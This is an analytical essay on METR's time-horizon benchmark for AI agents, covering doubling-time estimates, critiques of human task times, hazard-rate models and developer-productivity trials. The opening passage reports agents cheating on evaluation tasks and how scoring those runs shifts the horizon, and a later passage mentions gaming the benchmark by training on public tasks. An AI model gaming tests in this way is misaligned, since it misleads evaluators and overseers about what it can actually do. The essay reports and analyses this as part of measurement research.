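Runs in which the model cheats can be counted as failures, counted as successes or excluded. Counting them as failures gives the lowest time horizon, and counting them as successes gives the highest. Excluding them presumably gives the figure in between. METR normally corrects the score when a run passes by cheating, so the 11-hour figure is closest to its usual practice.

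An invented example shows how the gap gets so large. An agent tries ten tasks that each take people 16 hours. It completes four honestly, fails two and cheats on four. The horizons below assume a slope of 0.5 per doubling.

| Treatment of the four cheating runs | Pass rate at 16 hours | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 40% | 9 hours |
| Left out | 67% | 42 hours |
| Successes | 80% | 109 hours |

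The three horizons differ so much because the agent passes most of the shorter tasks, and there are no tasks long enough to show where it stops succeeding. None of the three ways of scoring cheating runs is clearly right. Counting them as failures may underestimate the agent, since it might have been able to do the tasks properly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do, and leaving them out assumes that it cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't do.

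The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, the treatment of cheating changes the figure by the equivalent of about a year and a half of progress. Cheating by an OpenAI agent was unsurprising by then, given GPT-5.5's record on SWE-Marathon. In August, Mythos Preview was still the last model on METR's chart.

### TH2 and the November 2026 update

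METR responded with a new set of tasks, TH2. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting, TH2 adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers abilities relevant to automating AI research, which its full title also describes as "getting harder to measure".

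For tasks of around 40 hours, it is hard to avoid estimating how long a human would take instead of measuring it, because measurement is expensive. At the expert rate of $143.61 an hour that Kwa and colleagues assumed, one attempt at a 40-hour task costs about $5,700. Only about half of the human attempts at METR's earlier tasks succeeded. If the same held for 40-hour tasks, each usable time would cost about $11,500, and three usable times for each of 30 tasks would cost about a million dollars. Adding long tasks means that models fail some tasks again, which helps fix the top of the curve, but errors in the estimated lengths of those tasks shift that whole end of the curve.

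Press accounts put GPT-6 Astra's horizon in the update at about a work week and the doubling time at 3.6 months. If a work week means 40 hours, both figures fit METR's earlier readings. GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes in August 2025, and reaching 40 hours by Astra's release 13 months later would take about 3.5 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. Starting from Opus 4.6 in February 2026 gives 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months. Both calculations mix two sets of tasks, and the move from TH1 to TH1.1 changed GPT-5's reading by 55%. The calculations make a break in the trend during 2026 unlikely, but they are too imprecise to distinguish a doubling time of 3.6 months from one of four.

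As with earlier horizons, the week is that of a capable newcomer on one coherent task, not a programmer's ordinary working week.

### Tests of judgment

Companies have trained recent models heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where software can check success. Automatic tests can check whether a program works, but not whether an experiment is worth running. A time horizon measured on coding tasks could therefore grow quickly while agents hardly improved at choosing research directions. METR's update includes two tests of work that depends more on judgment.

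In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements contradict each other if the bar marks a design good enough for METR to use. They are consistent if the bar is lower, such as a competent proposal, or if the designs judged useless came from earlier models. The ratings are more informative than the finding that no design was useful because they show a change over time, although a "borderline" model is still some way from one that METR could rely on to design its tests.

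In the other test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Nobody can write a program to check these scores either, so the result depends on whose judgments count as the standard.

Neither test yields a time horizon, because both rely on people's ratings of a single kind of work. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has called for evaluations beyond tidy problems, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short. OpenAI had reported two days earlier that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set.

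### Comparing the doubling times

METR's original study found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months. Newsroom America states that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but that figure came later, from newer models. The two estimates differ mainly because they cover different periods.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Models counted | Version | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
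| 207 days | 3.4 times | 2019 to spring 2025 | TH1 | 50% |
| 196 days | 3.6 times | 2019 to late 2025 | TH1 | 50% |
| 165 days | 4.6 times | 2023 to late 2025 | TH1 | 50% |
| 131 days | 6.9 times | 2023 to late 2025 | TH1.1 | 50% |
| 109 days | 10 times | 2024 to late 2025 | TH1 | 50% |
| 89 days | 17 times | 2024 to late 2025 | TH1.1 | 50% |
| 4.2 months | 7.2 times | As of May 2026 | TH1.1 | 80% |

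Starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 shortens the doubling time on the TH1 tasks from 196 days to 109. Switching to the TH1.1 tasks has a smaller effect, shortening the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 doesn't change with the new tasks, partly because METR had to keep the TH1 readings for models from before 2023. GPT-4's lower reading on TH1.1 also makes growth look slower up to 2023 and faster afterwards, and these effects cancel out over the whole period.

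The 89-day doubling time is the weakest of METR's estimates. It rests on a short period and few leading models, and METR gives no interval for it. The TH1.1 interval for the period since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. The 89-day estimate also predates the March correction. If that correction lowered the newest readings by 20% and left those from two years earlier unchanged, the doubling time would rise to roughly 93 days.

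Estimates of the doubling time can also change within a few months. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 135 days for that year so far, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. By the end of the year, METR's estimate for the whole period since 2024, on the same TH1 tasks, was 109 days, shorter than Greenblatt's figure for either year. Greenblatt may have fitted the line differently, but METR had also added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Opus 4.5 by then, and two strong models at the end of a short series have a large effect on the fitted slope.

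The choice of success rate affects individual readings more than the trend. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%, and the UK AI Security Institute's 4.2-month doubling time, from May 2026, refers to METR's 80% horizon. When Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% in November, its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, which The Decoder noted was about the same as older models'. In February, METR's first 80% reading for Opus 4.6, before the correction, was more than twice as long, at 1 hour 3 minutes.

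Errors in the human times have little effect on the estimated growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis with uncertainty in those times included, using code written almost entirely by AI. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves changed more, rising by 28 to 47% when failed human attempts were accounted for. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people changed them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the doubling time could also be wrong if METR happened to give its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR.

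Equal proportional increases in the time horizon don't always reflect equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that, on METR's tasks, going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The horizon rose 11-fold in the 21 months between GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) and o1 (about 40 minutes), mostly within the easier range. It then rose eightfold in the 11 months between o1 and Opus 4.5, through the harder range. So the speed-up after 2024 was probably real, and unadjusted doubling times may even understate it.

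The best single estimate of the time horizon's doubling time for the models of 2025 and 2026 is about four months. The long-run estimates of 196 to 207 days include a period of slower growth, and the 89-day estimate fits later readings less well.

### Evidence from other measurements

Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability, including its own Capabilities Index. It found a clear speed-up in several of them around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. Programming and mathematics dominate the measures that cover enough models, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check.

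In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that progress on its own cybersecurity tasks was running ahead of the earlier trend. This came from a different evaluator using different tasks, so the fast growth is less likely to be a result of METR's choice of tasks. The evidence is only partly independent, though, because METR's tasks also include cybersecurity and both sets favour problems with a definite solution.

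*Think Fast*, a 2026 study, measured time horizons with most features of an agent removed. Models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning, so the score reflects what a model can work out before it writes anything. The study's median forecast was that these horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on the same tasks, without chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning. It puts the 50% horizon between 8 minutes and 1 hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. The range is so wide because Astra came close to saturating this set of tasks too. Even the low end is above the figure forecast for 2028. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate from mathematics alone is 30 minutes. Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks in which each step depends on the one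 before, such as following a chain of look-ups.

If the work-week reading is right, Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is roughly 80 times its half-hour horizon without written reasoning. The two horizons were measured on different tasks, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how much of an agent's horizon comes from reasoning in text, using tools and correcting its own errors. Horizons have also grown without those aids, so better scaffolds and longer reasoning can't account for all of the rise in METR's chart.

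## Whether human task length is a sound measure of difficulty

Measuring a time horizon means assuming that tasks which take people longer are also harder for agents. This is broadly true of METR's software tasks. In the 2025 study, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates. The assumption doesn't hold everywhere. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's follow-up, which found a low correlation for questions about videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

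Even for software, critics have criticized the human completion times, the tidiness of the tasks, the 50% success threshold and the shape of the fitted curve. Some of these faults would make the time horizons wrong without changing how fast they grow.

### Who did the tasks, and how long they took

In *Against the METR graph* (2026), Witkin considers the human times the most serious weakness. METR recruited 140 people for HCAST, its main task set, mostly through its employees' professional networks. He estimates that a typical task's rating in the 2025 study is based on about three successful attempts, many of them by the same people.

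He also objects that METR paid by the hour, so people earned more by working slowly. Slow work would make the tasks look longer and the agents more capable. But METR also rewarded speed with a bonus for the fastest person on each task, equal to the full hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone spent on it. On a task that averaged four hours, someone paid $80 an hour could gain $80 by taking an extra hour, but risked losing a $320 bonus.

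The time people take on a task also includes work that has little to do with its difficulty. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This may be one reason Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises across tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

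Witkin is right that the sample is small and unrepresentative, but this matters much more for the horizons than for their growth. If all the times were off by the same factor, the doubling time wouldn't change. Kwa and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only the fastest person's time on each task, and then only the slowest person's, and found that the results largely held.

An error that grows with task length changes the doubling time, but not by much. If METR overstated the length of long tasks by twice the factor it did for tasks a thousandth as long, recorded time would grow as true time to the power of 1.1, because 1,000^0.1 is about 2. A measured doubling time of 207 days would then correspond to a true one of 207 × 1.1, or about 228 days.

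The longest tasks are a bigger worry, because METR has mostly estimated how long they take people instead of measuring it. A consistent error in those estimates would affect the part of the chart readers care about most.

### Newcomers and people who know the code

METR's comparison with its own maintainers shows that a task can have two very different human times. Four of the issues have times for both groups. Maintainers graded the solutions as they would a colleague's code. A score of 1 meant ready to merge, 0.75 meant mergeable with small quibbles, 0.25 meant changes were needed first, and 0 meant fundamentally wrong.

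| Issue in METR's own code | Maintainer | Contractor | Average score of o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a "file not found" error | 5 min | 81 min | 0.875 |
| Second part of a two-part issue | 5 min | 69 min (slight variant) | 0.85 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0 |
| Correct the weights in a bootstrap | 20 min | 113 min, score 0.25 | 0 |

With o1's 39-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6 per doubling, the curve predicts 3.2 successes on the four issues from the maintainers' times and 1.3 from the contractors'. The model's average scores add up to 1.7, which is closer to the prediction from the contractors' times. Four issues are too few to settle the matter, but the result is consistent with METR's conclusion that horizons correspond better to the work of people who lack context.

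Newcomers and agents struggled for different reasons. The contractors, who were new to the project, often didn't know its tools. One of their questions was "what is DVC?" (DVC is a program for managing data). The agents didn't have this problem, but they had trouble with the larger context of the code. An agent that succeeds as often as a newcomer can't necessarily replace one, because a newcomer learns the project within weeks.

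If contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, a 40-hour horizon corresponds to 2.2 to 8 hours of a maintainer's time. The range probably exaggerates the gap for long tasks, because a newcomer who spends a week on one has time to learn the code. METR also designed most of its tasks to need little context, and its testers were probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortens the recorded times. Still, the time a company's own staff would need for a task is a poor guide to whether to hand it to an agent.

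### Tidy tasks and messy work

Kwa and colleagues list several ways their tasks are easier than real work. Software scores every task, which excludes work whose quality is a matter of judgment. Agents don't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, and they rarely have to ration a limited resource. A single mistake rarely has severe consequences, and the environment usually changes only when the agent changes it.

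Two contractors and a researcher rated the messiness of METR's tasks. A task counted as having irreversible mistakes, for example, if a fairly weak professional would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering the achievable score during the first half of the work. As they rated it, messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that task length left unexplained.

With a slope of 0.6, doubling the length of a task near an agent's horizon lowers the agent's success rate by about 15 percentage points, so one messy feature, which lowers it by eight points, has about the same effect as making the task 45% longer. By the same arithmetic, writing a good research paper, which has 9 to 15 messy features compared with an average of 3.2 for METR's tasks, would be as hard as a METR task of average messiness that takes people roughly 9 to 80 times as long. This extrapolates far beyond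 METR's messiest tasks.

The transcripts give some idea of what goes wrong. In two of the hardest tasks for their length, agents had to work out a hidden function while limiting how many guesses they tested. In another task, the machine had documentation for an interface, but agents typically guessed the commands and read the documentation only after an error. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these habits may have changed.

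Witkin argues that METR's headline result should have been performance on the messier half of its tasks, because no model succeeded on more than 30% of them. Those tasks are closer to real work, but they also tend to be longer, and METR has very few short, messy ones, so the low success rate partly reflects length. The rate also comes from an early set of models and doesn't show whether agents were getting better at messy work.

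Agents were improving at messier tasks about as fast as at tidier ones. If that continued, messiness would delay their progress but not stop it. A gap of 9 to 80 times in task length is 3.1 to 6.4 doublings, which would take about one to two years at four months per doubling. Progress on work as messy as a research paper could still be slower.

The kind of task can matter even more than its messiness. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives the example of OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks that take people a median of about 112 seconds. When Epoch AI wrote, the best systems solved a little over 40% of them, compared with about 73% for people. Yet models could already find information within minutes in texts that would take most people days to read. A horizon measured on METR's software tasks can therefore overstate or understate what agents can do on other kinds of task.

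### Why half the time?

Marcus and Ernest Davis, in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), praise METR's tasks but consider its scale arbitrary. They object to combining human time with a 50% success rate, because the time depends on incidental features of the task. Counting the words in a passage, for example, takes longer if the passage is longer or the alphabet is unfamiliar. They suspect that someone could assemble two reasonable sets of tasks, one averaging 30 seconds for humans and the other 20 minutes, and that GPT-4 would get half of each right. The chart's four-minute horizon for GPT-4 would then mean very little.

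The objection that human time is a poor measure of difficulty largely holds for GPT-4, whose horizon falls in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly depends on human time. When they replaced METR's straight line between log time and difficulty with a flexible curve, the horizons of six models in the range of 2 to 15 minutes changed substantially, and some moved outside METR's original 95% intervals. Below 2 minutes and above 30, difficulty rises with human time much as METR assumes, so the objection is weaker for the early models and for those released since 2025.

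METR's main reason for choosing 50% is practical. The horizon at a given success rate is easiest to estimate where a small change in task length makes the biggest difference to the result, and on a logistic curve that point is 50%. For tasks near the chosen success rate p, the variance of the estimated log horizon is approximately

variance = 1 / (N b² p(1 − p))

where N is the number of independent attempts and b is the slope. The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.16 at 80% and 0.0099 at 99%. The same precision therefore takes about 1.6 times as many attempts at 80% as at 50%, and 25 times as many at 99%.

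Whether a 50% success rate is useful depends on how long the work takes to check. METR's maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade a submission. If checking always took that long and a maintainer had to redo the work when the agent failed, the agent would have to succeed more than 70% of the time (3.5/5) to save time on a fix that takes the maintainer 5 minutes. On a two-hour task, it would have to succeed only about 3% of the time. Real reviews of long tasks take longer than 3.5 minutes, so the 3% figure is too low, but an agent that fails half the time can still be worth using when its work is much quicker to check than to do.

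Work that nobody checks may require a success rate of 99% or more. Marcus points out that METR has no data at such levels, which makes it tempting to rely on the fitted curve instead.

### How the risk of failure changes during a task

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord proposed a simple rule for reliability at other lengths. A task is a series of steps, and each could end the attempt. If the risk of failure is the same for every minute of human work, the chance of success is

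P = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the task's human time and h is the 50% horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of length h, a 25% chance at 2h and a 12.5% chance at 3h. Statisticians call the risk of failing in the next minute, for an agent that hasn't failed yet, the hazard rate. Under this rule, an agent that has got through the first hour is no more or less likely to fail in the next minute than it was at the start.

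Hamilton (2026) tried a more general curve, the Weibull distribution, which can be written as

P = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's rule. The hazard falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton compared agents to large, long-lived animals, which would die of cancer before maturity if they hadn't evolved better ways of correcting errors in their cells. Similarly, an agent's hazard would fall if it corrected its errors better as tasks grew longer. He estimated k at less than 1 for every model.

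Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), accepted this and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. He puts k at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. If people and agents had the same 50% horizon, people would therefore do better than agents on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

The choice of curve hardly affects the 50% horizon, but it greatly affects the 99% horizon. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, METR's first figure for Claude Opus 4.5, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of −289 × log2(0.99), or 4.2 minutes. On METR's logistic curve, the log-odds of success fall by about 0.4 (0.405 before rounding) each time task length doubles. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, so the task has to be ln(99)/0.405, or 11.3, halvings shorter than the 50% horizon, which is about 7 seconds.

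| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Chance on a 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 93 min | 4.2 min | 10% |
| Logistic, slope 0.405 | 27 min | 7 seconds | 33% |
| Weibull, k = 0.48 | 27 min | 2.5 seconds | 29% |

The k of 0.48 in the last row makes the Weibull curve match METR's 50% and 80% horizons. With that value, the logistic and Weibull curves agree well on long tasks, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of almost three. Ord reports a bigger difference in Hamilton's analysis, where the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth of the logistic curve's. Hamilton found that the logistic curve fitted slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in principle.

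Several models have perfect scores on METR's 66 shortest questions, but 66 questions are too few to determine a 99% horizon. Even if the questions are independent, 66 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 4.4%, at 95% confidence. No published horizon can support a claim that an agent is 99% reliable on ten-minute tasks. That claim would require a large test on tasks of that length.

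### A falling curve doesn't show a falling hazard

Hamilton and Ord inferred what happens during a task by comparing tasks of different lengths. Zhao argued in November 2026 that this doesn't work, because tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty.

A hypothetical agent has a constant hazard within each task. At every task length, half of its tasks are hard, with a half-life of 100 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 1,600 minutes.

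| Task length | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 100 min | 73% |
| 200 min | 58% |
| 400 min | 45% |
| 500 min | 42% |

As task length increases from 0 to 100 minutes, the agent's success rate falls by 27%. From 400 to 500 minutes, it falls by only about 7% of its value at 400 minutes, because nearly all the successes at that length are on easy tasks. Someone who sees only the overall success rates would conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, although its risk of failure stays constant during each task.

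Zhao proves that any logistic horizon curve that is flat enough could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards. A curve is flat enough if its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, as it is for Opus 4.5. The same curve could also come from tasks on which the hazard rises, so more data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

Repeated runs provide the missing information. With a constant hazard, succeeding twice on a 100-minute task is exactly as likely as succeeding once on a 200-minute task of the same kind, because both mean getting through 200 minutes of risk. This remains true when easy and hard tasks are mixed. In the example, two runs both succeed on 58% of the 100-minute tasks, the same as the single-run rate at 200 minutes. In Zhao's model, the two-run success rate at length t equals the single-run rate at a longer length:

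P(both runs succeed at t) = P(one run succeeds at 2^(1/k) × t)

A length ratio of exactly 2 means a constant hazard. A larger ratio indicates a falling hazard, and a smaller one a rising hazard.

In METR's data, repeated runs agree more than a constant hazard would predict. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which the 50% horizon for succeeding four times out of four was about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter. Zhao's own estimates, from tens of thousands of runs, provide no evidence of a falling hazard for any model, and they point to a rising hazard for all five leading models in the TH1 data. They still point to a rising hazard for those five when Zhao compares only runs started at different times, which reduces the risk that a shared technical fault made the results agree.

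The TH1.1 data are less clear. Nine of the ten leading models appear to have a rising hazard when Zhao uses all the tasks, but the result is inconclusive for all ten with only the tasks that have measured human times. METR's estimated times may therefore affect whether the hazard appears to rise, as well as the horizons, though the mix of tasks also differs between the two groups.

Zhao's conclusion depends on assumptions that can't be tested with METR's data. Tasks must vary in difficulty by the same amount at every length, and repeated runs must be independent apart from the difficulty of the task. An agent must also be as likely to fail a two-hour task as to fail during the first two hours of a four-hour task. If that last assumption is false, the results could mean that difficulty for agents grows faster than the time humans need. The paper is also new, and AI assistants did much of the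 mathematics and code, although Zhao checked the proofs and results.

Experiments that make the same task longer avoid most of this difficulty. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. In more than 3,100 runs, errors of planning and memory, such as forgetting an earlier constraint, made up a larger share of the failures as the tasks grew longer. Independent slips alone wouldn't produce this shift. The study doesn't estimate a hazard rate, though, and a language model classified most of the failures.

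Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment is more direct evidence, because every step was equally hard. Accuracy fell as the task went on, except in models that reasoned before answering. The hazard may therefore rise for some agents and stay nearly constant for others. Ord's claim that the hazard generally falls no longer has good support, but his warning that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain" now has more support.

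### Exponential, faster than exponential or levelling off?

Statistical criticism of individual models' horizons has largely not undermined the finding of long-term growth. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the models' abilities on a scale that isn't in minutes or hours, without assuming a linear relationship between log time and difficulty. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's log horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. The steady rise on METR's chart therefore isn't just a product of assuming linearity.

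The shape of the growth is harder to determine. Besides exponential and linear curves, Kwa and colleagues tried a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date, but it fitted poorly. They didn't pursue more flexible curves because 12 leading models were too few to fit them reliably.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fitted four trend shapes to the TH1.1 data up to GPT-5.2, using a statistical model that also estimates how hard each task is. On a logarithmic scale, the shapes were a straight line (exponential growth), a quadratic curve, a power law and a curve that levels off. All four fitted equally well but gave different forecasts. For reaching a horizon of 125 years of human work, the straight line gave a 95% range of June 2031 to October 2033, and the quadratic curve gave July 2028 to March 2032. Each range assumes that its shape is correct, so neither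 includes the uncertainty about which shape is right.

Readings since then haven't settled the question. The horizon rose from about 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 to about 6 hours for GPT-5.2 a year later, doubling every 3.8 months. It then rose to 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, doubling every 3.3 months. That looks like a slight acceleration, but the comparison mixes TH1.1 with TH2, and an error of a factor of two, which is modest for recent readings, would change the result. If Astra's true horizon were 20 hours, the second doubling time would be 5.2 months, a slowdown. If it were 80 hours, the doubling time would be 2.4 months, a rapid acceleration.

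Progress over short periods is hard to measure for other reasons too. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that METR's confidence intervals are too wide to separate models whose abilities obviously differ. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. Because the task topics are public, a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, even unintentionally. A commenter replied that the six-year trend and the exponential growth on other data sets don't depend on those few tasks.

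Training on the tasks themselves would be a more serious problem. Witkin notes that about 34% of the full HCAST set has public solutions. Among the 35 task families he could identify in the 2025 study, 11 had public solutions and another 10 contained public tasks. He doesn't show how many answers the models had memorized or how much this raised their time horizons. The models had not seen METR's five internal issues before, and they did about as well on them as expected from the contractors' times, but five issues are too few to rule out an effect on the trend.

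Adding longer tasks may not clarify the shape of the trend. Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty might not rise steadily with human time beyond the roughly 30 hours that METR's older tasks cover. If 80-hour tasks are hardly harder for agents than 40-hour ones, a small gain in ability will double the horizon and look like an acceleration, but if they are much harder, the same gain will look like a slowdown. Researchers will have to estimate the difficulty of the new tasks from agents' results as well as from human times to distinguish these cases from a real change in the pace of progress.

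## Comparisons with human developers: speed, code quality and cost

A developer can't tell from a time horizon whether using an agent would save time, nor can a company tell whether the agent's code would be good enough and cheap enough to use. Researchers call the gain in speed or productivity from using AI "uplift", and the best way to measure it is to have people do similar work with and without AI.

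### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

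Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bug reports and feature requests, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then chose at random whether to allow AI on each task. If they allowed it, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor's code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Some earlier studies had counted lines of code or pull requests, which can rise with AI even if people get no more work done. METR avoided this by fixing the tasks in advance and comparing completion times:

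change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and took 19% longer with AI (95% interval: 2% to 39%). The raw averages differ by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

For a task that takes an hour without AI, the forecasts and results work out as follows:

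| | Change in time | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 37 min |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 37 min |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 min |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% | 48 min |
| Measured | +19% | 71 min |

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they misjudged the effect of AI, and months of using it hardly changed their minds.

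### Why AI slowed them down

The AI slowed the developers down even though they were free to work without it. Becker and colleagues suggest that the developers overused it because they believed it was helping. The researchers examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including this one.

The other four concern the projects and the tools. The developers knew their code very well, which left less for AI to contribute, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they knew best. By contrast, one developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change) thought AI had saved him three hours on a task that used them. The projects were also large and complex, and much of what contributors needed to know was not written down. Finally, the AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and more than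 half said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. In the screen recordings that Becker and colleagues labelled, developers spent about 9% of their time with AI reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it.

The researchers found evidence against several simpler explanations, such as cheating, outdated models and an unfamiliar editor, but the evidence on others was unclear. Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, so they may have done more than the task required, but this difference could easily be due to chance. People who relied heavily on AI may also have declined to take part. With 246 tasks, the trial was too small to test each explanation separately.

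The result applies to experts working on code they know, with the tools of early 2025. In an earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues cite, developers wrote a basic web server 56% faster with GitHub Copilot. Both results can be right, because the web server task was new to the developers but similar to much public code.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025, after many developers had switched to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

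| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, so the data alone don't show that AI saved time. METR (2026) nevertheless thinks that it probably did and that the estimates are too low because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, especially as METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks he thought would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

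A trial underestimates the time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. For example, if a hypothetical developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two, it saves 24% of the total time. If the developer holds back those two tasks, the trial measures a saving of 10%.

Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, and had trouble saying how long the first task had taken. Others didn't finish some of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI, and one finished none. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis of the data, made deliberately generous assumptions about the missing tasks and developers and arrived at a speed-up of 20%. The paper doesn't present this figure as a best guess, but it gives a rough idea of how much the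 missing data might matter.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the trial data suggest that recent models "cause material acceleration", while the full write-up calls them only very weak evidence about the size of the change. The write-up's description fits the intervals better. Results from the ten returning developers provide some evidence of improvement, since they compare the same people, but those developers had also had more practice with AI by then.

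Surveys avoid the problem of missing tasks but rely on people's impressions. METR (2026) surveyed people about their gains from AI around March 2026, and warned that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. In the first trial, the developers' own estimate was wrong by 39 percentage points and had the wrong sign.

Another option is to compare two models, so that nobody has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program that fine-tunes a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measures the gain from a newer model but doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

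### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Code that passes the tests may still need a lot of work from a developer. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two of the projects in the first trial, which had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points). METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its solutions, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that none could be merged without changes.

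All four passing solutions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The researchers estimated that these four needed an average of 26 minutes of further work, and that all 15 solutions needed an average of 42 minutes. The maintainers had needed 78 minutes from scratch, so starting from the agent's draft should have saved time, but the trial found the opposite. The researchers, however, could compare each draft with the finished human solution. Developers in the trial had no such solution, and they also had to write the prompts, wait for the output and judge the draft.

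In March, METR (2026) published a larger review, which had four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) judge 296 fixes by five models. Nearly all the fixes had passed the benchmark's tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each fix, and asked them to overlook missing tests because the models hadn't been told to write any.

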